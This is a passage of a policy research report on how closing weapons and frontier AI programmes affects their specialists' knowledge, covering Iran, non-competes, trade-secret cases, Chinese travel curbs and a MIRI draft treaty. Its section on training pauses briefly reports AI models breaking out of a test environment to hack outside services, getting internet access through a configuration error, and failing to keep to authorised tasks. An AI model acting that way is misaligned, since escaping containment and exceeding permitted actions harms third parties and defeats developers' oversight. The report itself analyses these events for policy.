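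The evidence for lost capability comes mostly from the biographies of the men who died. Analysts know very little about those who survived, and they have no failed test or abandoned project to examine and no interviews with the successors. Lamson told Fox News that the damage and deaths are easier to identify than their effect on Iran's capabilities. The evidence supports a delay of months or a few years from the attacks as a whole. It is reasonable to believe that the killings also made a first weapon less likely to work, but nobody has shown that Iran can no longer build one.

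### What inspectors could see by late 2026

The IAEA had still not returned to the bombed sites in November 2026. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency was especially worried about a plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the year before but never let it inspect. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes the agency's request for "incremental steps" towards access.

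Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said he could not confirm that Iran's nuclear activities were peaceful. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* also reports that in October he had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild its damaged nuclear facilities. A shortage of experts could explain the inactivity, but so could fear of another strike or a decision to wait. An Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors would get no access to those facilities until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met.

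On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" over access to sites and materials (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Even full inspections would mainly account for uranium and equipment, and would not show whether a new manager understood his predecessor's work.

Asculai, who spent more than forty years at Israel's atomic energy commission and also worked for the IAEA, told Cohen (2026, *The threat from Isfahan*) that Iran had "all the personnel required and all the knowledge", and most or all of the equipment, though he thought the strikes and earlier operations had delayed the programme substantially. Avner Vilan, a former senior Israeli security official, had said at the July conference that Iran retained the technical expertise to continue. Neither man published evidence about particular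 specialists, but both had reason to know the subject, and both contradicted a claim that would have made their own country's campaign look more successful.

### If the state loses control of its specialists

A campaign against specialists could also spread their knowledge. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association warned in the spring of 2026 that Iranian nuclear scientists might sell their expertise to other states or armed groups. She worried mainly about what would happen if the government collapsed or serious internal instability followed the war, and considered the immediate risk of nuclear terrorism low. Bunn worried that junior staff might try to sell uranium to save themselves, as some did after the Soviet collapse.

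The Soviet record gives some reason to doubt that many scientists would join foreign programmes, since most who emigrated chose the West and few such programmes could use a specialist without his team. Iranian specialists would have an additional reason to leave, because staying at their old institutes could get them killed. Israel offered safety to informants, but only people prepared to betray their colleagues could accept. Someone who wants neither to inform nor to work on weapons would need a safe civilian job, and bombing universities makes such jobs harder to find.

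### Legal and moral objections

The laws of war allow armies to attack enemy soldiers, but they protect civilians except while those civilians take a direct part in hostilities. In its 2009 guidance on this rule, the International Committee of the Red Cross generally does not count weapons research as direct participation. Some experts it consulted doubted that this would hold in extreme cases, such as that of the nuclear weapons specialists of the Second World War. A few of the men on Israel's list may have been lawful targets as members of the armed forces. News reports described Seddighi Saber, for example, as a Revolutionary Guards officer. The killings before 2025 are harder to defend legally if they took place outside an armed conflict, where a state may normally use lethal force only against an imminent threat to life.

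Supporters can reply that a nuclear weapon might kill hundreds of thousands of people, and that a government facing this danger should not have to wait until the weapon is finished. How much this justifies depends on how close the danger was. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* reports that Grossi said during the June 2025 war that his agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to move to a weapon.

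The attacks also killed many of the scientists' relatives. Tahereh Taheri, who had a doctorate in chemical engineering, died in a strike apparently aimed at her husband, Asghar Hashemitabar. She is one of the eight people the Institute added to Israel's list. Another is Majid Tajan Jari, an AI researcher who died after a building opposite his home exploded and who may not have been a target. Someone with no public link to weapons work may still have had a secret one, but a government that kills such a person has the burden of showing it.

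Extending the campaign to possible replacements is even harder to justify morally. An attacker can at least point to what a senior SPND manager has done, but a recent graduate in nuclear engineering may have done nothing towards a weapon and might have refused if asked.

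## What specialists would carry out of restricted frontier AI work

Governments have closed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, and researchers have traced some of the staff. A restricted frontier AI effort works on the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, and either a state keeps its staff, models or methods secret or a company guards them about as strictly. By December 2026, there was no public sign that any such effort had closed and dispersed its staff. We can therefore judge what its specialists would take with them only by comparison with weapons programmes and from a few cases that come close.

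### Cases that come close

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. According to Cowan's *The Soldier's Servant*, the commission wanted the programme to have the Defense Department's highest priority rating, which puts a contract ahead of a supplier's other orders. The Trump White House has since likened its AI initiative, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project. Neither the recommendation nor the Genesis Mission is publicly known to have led to a secret central laboratory. The new Super Intelligence Force is a task force with 120 days to report to the president on AI risks and standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

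Several writers dislike the comparison with the bomb. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the US government started the bomb project, oversaw it and then controlled the technology. Adam Tooze, a contributing editor at the Financial Times, adds that the main figures in AI are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest. Some people want the state to manage or even own AI, which R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes. For now, if a government shut down a restricted AI effort, most of the specialists affected would be employees of private companies, and a rival could hire them the next day.

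Companies already restrict some of their models. In September 2026 OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities of its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to authorised tasks in internal tests. Both decisions limited who could use the models without closing the teams that built them.

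OpenAI's training pauses were more like a closure. In July 2026 some of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then began a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI says meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

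A second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause covered the company's most capable models and lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had AI agents attack its own defences during the pause and fixed the flaws they found before resuming training on 1 October. The staff kept their jobs and presumably learned something about containment, much as American weapons physicists learned different skills after testing stopped. Even if they had done nothing, they would have lost only about 1% of their skill in 11 days at the decay model's rate of 30% a year, so the pauses provide very little evidence about the effects of a lasting closure.

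Some AI teams have broken up, though none was a restricted programme. The best documented is the Google DeepMind team behind AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reports that the company moved most of the original authors to other projects over the past year, and that nearly a quarter of the full-time authors have left the company. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the work, and two AlphaFold colleagues left for Anthropic, a rival, which therefore gained people who already knew how to work together.

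In September 2026, Microsoft merged its AI Frontiers group of about 50 people into its much larger Microsoft AI division. Langford (2026), who helped set up the group, gives a first-hand account in *The End of AI Frontiers*. He complains that the division's leaders believe in building bigger models and are "aggressively not research". He is hardly neutral, but his complaint resembles that of the German rocket engineers in Russia, who had little chance to do the work they were good at.

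Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a team has closed. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed models for catastrophic risks, and moved senior members elsewhere in the company. OpenAI denied this, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), and said its research leaders in those fields all reported to the head of safety.

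### What the staff know

Much of an AI laboratory's knowledge is explicit, because the laboratory makes software. Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, in *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, list code, model designs, training data and optimisation methods among the secrets a company may lose when an employee leaves. They think such secrets could save a competitor years of work and billions of dollars. They are lawyers writing for potential clients, so they have some reason to rate the danger highly.

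Judgement about large training runs is harder to write down. In a training run, thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. When a measurement looks odd, somebody has to decide whether to stop, go back or carry on, and a wrong decision can waste a great deal of money. Few people have made such decisions on the largest runs, because there have been few of them.

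Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?* quotes a press report about a handful of leading researchers with "tribal knowledge" that is almost impossible to replicate. According to the report, researchers from rival companies have lived in the same group houses in San Francisco and discussed papers there, so some of this knowledge probably passes between companies. Meta was trying to hire these leading researchers at the time. Like the weapons designers who opposed a test ban, the researchers had an interest in describing their skills as irreplaceable.

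Langford writes that building a good pipeline for creating models takes substantial effort, and that he knows of at least four attempts, apparently all within Microsoft. His own group shared its code with all of Microsoft Research, but the other three did not. In principle, one team could have copied another's code, so the repeated work may mean that the code is of limited use without the people who wrote it, or only that the teams did not share it.

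Staff also know what failed. *Hivemind* (2026), a paper on workplaces in general, lists past failures and the reasons for design decisions among the things employees rarely write down, often because they are too busy or don't know who would benefit. Knowledge of failures is usually unwritten but not strictly tacit. Someone who spent six months on a training method that didn't work can warn a new employer in one sentence, whereas a feel for training runs may take years to pass on. A specialist's first few conversations in a new job could be unusually valuable to the employer.

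The ability to run a large team depends more on the other people in it than other skills do. Langford and his colleagues set up AI Frontiers because one researcher with a clever idea could no longer move fast enough or assemble convincing comparisons alone. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) similarly argues that constant staff moves harm research programmes, which depend on trust, institutional knowledge and people who have worked together. A research director who leaves alone takes management experience but has to build those relationships again.

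There is no good measure of how much of this knowledge is tacit. *PRAXIS (2026)*, a study of AI programs that write software, offers some indirect evidence. In one case, an AI agent produced code that looked well structured but failed every test because it did not follow undocumented conventions. The agent gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. A competitor with a stolen copy of a laboratory's code might have the same problem, though its engineers could ask a former employee.

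### Five differences from weapons work

The table compares AI with weapons work on five points. Persistence means that former staff could still do the restricted work several years after the programme closed.

| | Weapons programmes | Frontier AI | Persistence in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce equipment | Nuclear material and special plants | Very large amounts of computing power | Less likely |
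| Ageing of knowledge | Old designs can still work | Methods can date within months | Less likely for people who leave the field |
| Ease of copying | Files are often of little use without staff | Code and trained models copy exactly | More likely |
| Legal job market | Small and often shrinking | Large and very well paid | More likely |
| Adjacent work | Uses some of the skills | Uses nearly all of them | More likely |

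Specialists who leave a laboratory lose access to its chips. Even at Microsoft, a lack of computing power often severely limited the work of Langford's group. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade. A former specialist without a very rich employer could not practise on the largest models, just as a weapons designer could do little without nuclear material.

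This barrier falls over time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released less than six months later, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly an eleventh as many. The two models score similarly on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, with 150.0 for GPT-5 and 148.2 for Kimi K2.5. Epoch calls its GPT-5 training figure speculative, but even if it were five times too high, Kimi K2.5 would have needed less than half as much computing as GPT-5. People who cannot afford to work at the frontier may soon be able to afford to work at the level it reached a year or two earlier.

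AI knowledge also goes out of date quickly. On the same index, the original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126, while GPT-5 nano, a small model from August 2025 that was far from leading, scores 141. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that AI is now speeding up research, which would further shorten the time a specialist's knowledge stays useful.

In the decay model, how much useful knowledge a specialist keeps depends heavily on their next job. If forgetting and obsolescence together remove 60% of that knowledge every year, so that r is 0.4, a specialist who does no related work has only about 6 of the original 100 points left after three years. A job at another AI company that restores 50 points a year would keep the same person above 80 indefinitely. These figures are invented, and they measure knowledge against a moving frontier. Someone who only wanted to rebuild a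 dangerous system from 2026 could still use the methods of 2026, even if they were outdated by then.

AI capabilities are more likely to persist after a restriction because models are easy to copy. Unlike the British and Soviet teams that set out to copy an American bomb, a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product and can run it on suitable chips without knowing how it was trained. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. Secrets can also leak without specialists leaving. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that the FBI has charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in a conference room where executives discussed confidential research, though no court has yet ruled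 on the charge.

The legal job market also helps specialists keep their skills in use. An AI specialist laid off in 2026 could probably choose between several companies, so they would have little financial reason to work for a hostile state. Few of South Africa's laid-off weapons engineers had that choice. But if a law closed frontier work at every company at once, thousands of people with similar skills would be looking for work at the same time, and the market might start to resemble South Africa's in 1993.

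Most permitted AI work is similar to frontier work. An engineer who trains a modest model for a bank uses much the same code and methods as one who trains the largest models, although some problems appear only at large scale. The nearest weapons precedent is Iraq's missile industry, whose engineers kept their skills by working on missiles within the UN's range limit. A legal limit on the size of AI training runs might preserve skills in the same way, though how much skill survived would depend on where legislators set the limit.

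### Staff moves and the four-month lag

People already take knowledge with them when they move between AI companies. Parekh's *AI: 'Missionaries vs Mercenaries'* traces the recent contest for staff to the summer of 2025, when Meta offered nine-figure signing packages and hired five Chinese researchers from OpenAI in a single stretch. Keenable's *Frontier AI talent movement* (2026), which draws on a web search, lists 25 reported moves between January 2025 and August 2026. Six were from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up, to OpenAI. Three researchers went from Meta to OpenAI and two went the other way.

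The list covers only people well known enough to make the news, so it cannot show how many staff change employers each year. It also doesn't record what knowledge the people on it passed on. A researcher may have fully obeyed a confidentiality agreement and still have steered a new team away from an approach that had failed elsewhere.

Another sign of diffusion is how soon freely available models catch up. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them, while developers of closed models keep the weights private. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates, as of 29 May 2026, that open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, which corresponds to 8 points on the Capabilities Index. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months and 7 points.

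A single comparison in Epoch's data can also vary a lot. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on its release five months earlier. But the uncertainty ranges for the two scores mostly overlap, so the models could easily be in the wrong order.

Other measurements give different lags. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses another index and finds that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months before it. The best closed model was already well ahead of both, at 60 points against 51, so the 3.4 months measures how old the matched level was rather than how long open developers would need to reach the current frontier. Epoch reported in October that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

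*How far behind are open models* compares results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen. It concludes that public tests understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. Some of the services that host open models for private tests run them badly, which may explain part of the difference.

Even a precise estimate of the lag would be only a rough sign of how fast know-how spreads. Epoch measures what models can do, and a company can match a rival's model by hiring its staff, reading papers, training on the rival's output or having the same idea independently. Most of the staff moves above were between American or British laboratories, while many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, so the staff moves and the lag may be largely unrelated. These Chinese companies also have large teams and plenty of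 chips, so their speed is a poor guide to what a few former employees could do with far fewer resources.

Release dates are also a poor guide to what companies have built, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. If the work were restricted, outsiders might not know what they were trying to match, although France's experience with the bomb suggests that simply learning something is possible can encourage others to attempt it.

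The short lag still makes it hard to believe that frontier knowledge is almost impossible to replicate. If one restricted effort closed and the rest of the industry carried on, other companies would probably reach its level within a year or so, even if its former staff shared nothing. That estimate would not apply if the whole industry closed, because the lag depends on well-funded companies continuing to compete.

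### Capability stored in the models

Unlike the computer programs that weapons designers used, frontier AI models can do some of their developers' work. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes these models as writing their own internal code.

Anthropic has published the most specific figures. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it said that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September it said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported, and the second relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If the 26% figure is right, people still led about three quarters of the work. The share of code is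 a weaker guide to who holds the knowledge, because it counts a routine function the same as a difficult piece of design.

A saved AI model keeps its abilities for as long as the file survives, and one copy can serve many users if they have enough chips. No closed weapons programme left anything quite like this. The PCR machines that replaced a technician's knack are a partial precedent, but they cannot help design better PCR machines. A government that closed an AI effort would have to deal with the model's weights as well as the staff. Deleting a file is easy, but, as with weapons records, officials could seldom be certain that they had found every copy.

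A shelved model still exists. The reports about GPT-6.1 Astra concerned its public release. OpenAI has been training its frontier models again since 1 October, and it could develop a shelved model further without releasing it.

Philosophers disagree about whether a model can have tacit knowledge, and *Where Polanyi Meets Galois (2026)* describes part of the dispute. Budding argues that language models can acquire it, using a definition that requires a certain kind of internal structure. The philosopher who proposed that definition denied that neural networks meet it. Collins and Thorne reply that some tacit knowledge belongs to communities, which would mean that no single model or person could have it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference (2026)* reports that further training can help a model predict people's preferences better than it can explain them. That looks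 like a form of tacit knowledge, but it is very different from knowing when to stop a training run.

Models may also help people record what they know. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves (2026)* describes using models to find patterns in experts' behaviour and teach those patterns to novices. If AI laboratories did this with their own engineers, more of the engineers' judgement would be written down, and a later team could restart the work with fewer veterans. The coding agent's failure with undocumented conventions suggests that such records would have gaps, and that a model using them might not detect the gaps.

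Fewer people may be learning the work. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before (2026)*, a paper on software developers, warns that AI increasingly does the routine tasks that juniors used to learn from. After ten years of relying on its models for such tasks, a laboratory might have a few ageing experts, many employees who had mostly supervised machines, and a model that could do much of the remaining work. Closing it would release fewer skilled people than its headcount suggested. Officials could interview the staff, as inspectors did in Iraq, but would find it harder to establish what the model could do. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits of frontier developers, told Associated Press that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing".

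## Rules and incentives for specialists who leave restricted AI work

An AI company or a government can limit how departing specialists use what they know by delaying their next job, restricting what they may disclose, stopping them from travelling or paying them to do something else. Companies and states already use several of these measures on AI staff, mostly to stay ahead of rivals. Nobody is known to have tried them on the staff of a frontier AI project that has shut down, so the evidence comes from ordinary job changes and a few court cases, supplemented by analogies with weapons programmes.

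### Non-competes and garden leave

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining or starting a rival business for some time after leaving. California, where many leading AI companies are based, has banned such clauses. In the United Kingdom, as the Department for Business and Trade explains in its *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses* (2025), a clause is enforceable only if the employer can show that it is reasonable. The department worries that workers obey clauses a court would reject, partly because the loser generally pays the winner's legal costs. About 5 million employees in Great Britain have a non-compete, typically lasting around six months.

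Google DeepMind, which is based in London, uses noncompete clauses. According to TechSpot, former employees told Business Insider that people working on projects such as the Gemini models often faced six-month restrictions, and that senior researchers could face a year. Some spend the time on garden leave, receiving full pay but barred from working for a competitor. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that Google defended its clauses as standard.

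A delay should matter more in AI than in a slower field. If specialists who do no related work lose 60% of their useful knowledge in a year, the invented rate used earlier for AI, they lose about 37% in six months. The real loss is probably smaller, because someone on garden leave can still read papers. The Soviet cooling-off period for German nuclear specialists lasted longer than a year, yet Gernot Zippe still knew more about centrifuges afterwards than Western researchers did. AI methods become outdated faster than centrifuge designs, so a year's wait may achieve more today, but this is a guess from analogy.

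Having to wait out a non-compete does not change where people want to work. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, of the researchers and engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff through public information. They cover DeepMind's staff worldwide and do not show who had a non-compete.

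Economists have studied the effect on ordinary workers more directly. The department cites a 2019 study in which stronger enforcement led people to stay with their employers, especially in knowledge-intensive jobs, and a 2021 study in which it reduced earnings by up to 4%. These averages may not apply to a researcher with a nine-figure offer, who can afford to wait.

British ministers are considering a time limit on non-compete clauses, a complete ban, a ban below a certain salary, or a combination. The Competition and Markets Authority supports a ban for lower earners and a time limit for everyone else, while TheCityUK (2026), which represents the financial industry, opposes bans and restrictions. Leading AI researchers would earn more than any likely threshold, so the time limit would matter most to them. A previous government announced a three-month limit in 2023 but never introduced it.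 Hausfeld's *Rethinking non-compete clauses* reports that American federal regulators moved against non-competes in 2024, then retreated in September 2025 after legal challenges.

Non-compete clauses would be poorly suited to a closure. A British employer can enforce one only to protect a legitimate business interest, and a company that had given up frontier AI might struggle to show it still had one. The contract that André Buys drafted for former weapons staff is closer to what a government would need, because it bars people from a kind of work in any country and pays them for agreeing to this. A Californian court might refuse to enforce such a contract unless the work itself was illegal.

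### Confidentiality and trade-secret cases

Confidentiality clauses let people change jobs but forbid them to pass on an employer's secrets. Companies can use them in both California and Britain. A company that suspects a breach can sue, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges for the theft of trade secrets.

In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its chatbot Grok, to new jobs at OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the suit in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

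xAI's second attempt concerned an engineer, Xuechen Li, who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. In June Lin dismissed the case for good. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports her finding that xAI had not shown that Li disclosed any secrets in the presentation, or that OpenAI had induced him to take them. She also held that asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* explains. The litigator Sarah Tishler, in comments republished by Beck Reed Riden, summed up the principle as "hiring from a competitor is not the same as stealing trade secrets from one".

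Prosecutors did better against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who uploaded confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500 files, while a later indictment alleged over 1,000. Ding founded a company in China, and one of its documents claimed experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

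In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of trade-secret theft and economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* notes that this was above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

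In practice, trade-secret law protects files much better than it protects know-how. Ding's uploads left a record that prosecutors could show a jury. A researcher who remembers that a training method failed may breach a confidentiality clause by telling a new employer, but the old employer will probably never find out. South Africa's 1994 injunction was an easier case because the former staff made their threat in public.

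### Clearances, secrecy and export rules

A government can go further than a company by classifying the work. Staff then need a security clearance, which officials grant only after looking into their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. They must keep the secrets even after they leave and lose their access. Americans who handle classified information sign an agreement that binds them for life, and some agencies insist on reviewing anything their former staff publish. In 1980 the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, give up his earnings from a book he had published without this review, although the government did not argue in court that the book contained classified information.

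Most frontier AI work is private and unclassified, so these duties apply mainly to people who also work on government projects. Nuclear law offers a way to extend them. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone, including a private company, creates it, unless the government releases it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites this "born secret" rule as a precedent for AI. It acknowledges that the rule's constitutionality is unresolved, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against The Progressive, a magazine that planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb.

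Secrecy rules for AI specialists would need to be much clearer than those South Africa gave its weapons staff, who disagreed about whether everything was secret or only the technical details. Nuclear weapons designers had few reasons to discuss their methods outside work, but AI researchers use many of the same methods in restricted and ordinary products, and would need to know which ones they could use in a new job.

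American export law also covers conversations inside the country. If a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, and the company may need a licence first. The rule exempts published research and permanent residents. Ding had become a permanent resident in 2021, so Google would not have needed a licence to show him the designs he began copying the following year. The rule can limit who learns about controlled technology, but it was not meant to control where those people go afterwards.

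### Chinese limits on travel

The Chinese government restricts AI specialists' travel. Staff at the AI company DeepSeek began handing in their passports soon after it released its R1 model in early 2025, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that important AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba, needed official approval to travel overseas. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that officials chose these staff based on their importance to the country as well as their seniority and employer.

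By September, some executives' spouses and children also needed approval for travel, even short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both Bloomberg reports rely on anonymous sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to requests for comment.

A separate regulation, in effect since 15 September, lets central government departments ban citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. In Sinocism's translation, these bans have no stated time limit, while exit bans for some other offences last between six months and three years.

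Song and Guan, writing for the law firm Han Kun, say that officials may not use the power against someone solely because of their occupation or employer. But Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that the activities covered "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). The Japanese website Timewell (2026) had found no reported use of the technology provision by 6 November.

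China wants these people to keep doing frontier work, so its policy aims to retain them. There is no good evidence yet that it keeps knowledge in the country, and people who cannot travel can still send files abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* suggests that ambitious engineers may leave before they become important enough to restrict, and that Chinese researchers abroad may decide not to return. Iraq imposed its exit ban after many scientists had already left. If Chinese engineers respond as the Tom's Hardware article suggests, China would keep today's experts but lose some of the next generation.

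### The MIRI draft agreement

An international halt could close every frontier AI effort at about the same time. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft treaty for such a halt. The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has detailed provisions on researchers. MIRI believes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task, could cause human extinction.

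The MIRI draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 would have been nearly six times over the limit. But a limit on computing power would not be enough on its own, because researchers keep finding ways to train models more cheaply. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the calculations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today would fall to the limit in a little over four years:

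10²⁶ / 3⁴·² ≈ 10²⁴

The draft therefore also restricts research into better general training methods, training across scattered groups of chips, and the design and manufacture of AI chips. An international body would decide what governments should monitor and what they should prohibit. Governments could not fund, teach, supervise or publish prohibited research. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling, would remain legal.

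Each country would have an agency that knew the researchers working close to the prohibited fields and could penalise anyone who broke the rules. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had done restricted research, and the researcher's own government could watch. Other possible measures include tracking where these people work and placing auditors in former frontier laboratories.

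Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few people are involved. They counted 2,708 contributors named in six companies' publications, and estimated a total of about 5,000 researchers after allowing for companies that don't give such details. They believe only hundreds are critical. Zeki's data suggest a bigger task, since the firm tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, though many may not work on frontier models.

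The historical precedents are weaker than the draft implies. Scher and colleagues cite the Moscow science centre as a precedent for monitoring researchers' employment, but the centre's auditors had no right to ask what scientists did when they were not working on its projects. Scher and colleagues also compare the interviews to those of nuclear inspectors, but Iran kept inspectors from meeting many of the people they most wanted to question. A researcher may also be reluctant to reveal a secret project while an official from their own country is listening. To address this, the draft includes confidential reporting channels and asylum for informants and their families.

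Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, but argue that an unrestricted race is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. The strength of this argument depends on how likely superintelligence is. Someone who thinks it is unlikely would see tracking as a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection against a speculative danger.

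Another objection is that governments could pause later. Scher and colleagues reply that once a dangerous model exists, officials would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. This is a strong point, because people can easily copy a finished model. Other critics would rather build better defences. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may remain easier to carry out than to stop.

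They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and propose a staged approach. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advised against taking smaller steps first. In the United States, a ban on publishing and teaching would also raise the free-speech question that the courts left open in the *Progressive* case.

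### Paying specialists to do other AI work

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would leave many frontier researchers looking for work. They suggest that incentives could complement penalties, again citing the Moscow centre. A government could pay former frontier staff to test existing models for dangers, protect computer networks, build civilian tools or help verify an agreement. It could start with people leaving a single restricted effort, without waiting for a treaty.

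Such a programme would cost far more per person than the grants to former Soviet scientists, which were about $20 a day. Paying 5,000 researchers an average of $500,000 a year, a figure invented for illustration, would cost $2.5 billion a year. That is about 5% of the $52 billion a year that Anthropic alone has reportedly committed to computing infrastructure. But the best-paid frontier researchers would probably refuse the government's offer if rival companies could still legally hire them.

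Ball and Gerber's survey in Russia is still the main evidence that such payments influence scientists' choices. It is only a loose analogy for AI, because the Russian scientists were poor and most AI researchers are not.

Redirection would also keep many of the same skills in use. A researcher who tests whether a model could help someone make a weapon has to know how to make it perform at its best. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests uses much the same methods as training it to be more useful. The yearly renewal term *a* in the decay model would therefore be high.

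Biologists at Fort Detrick could no longer practise their offensive skills once only defensive work was allowed. A similar limit might partly solve the problem in AI. A government could let safety researchers study existing models but deny them enough chips for a very large training run, so they would gradually lose practice at managing one. They would still keep more relevant skill than the biologists did, because most of the methods are the same at a smaller scale.

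Supporters of redirection can reply that defence and verification need skilled people. Inspectors under the MIRI draft would have to tell whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one, and whether permitted training used only approved methods. An inspector who had never managed a training run might miss a disguised one. Past weapons programmes partly support this argument. South Africa kept its weapons builders on to dismantle the weapons they had built, and American officials brought Bill Patrick out of retirement to question a Soviet biologist.

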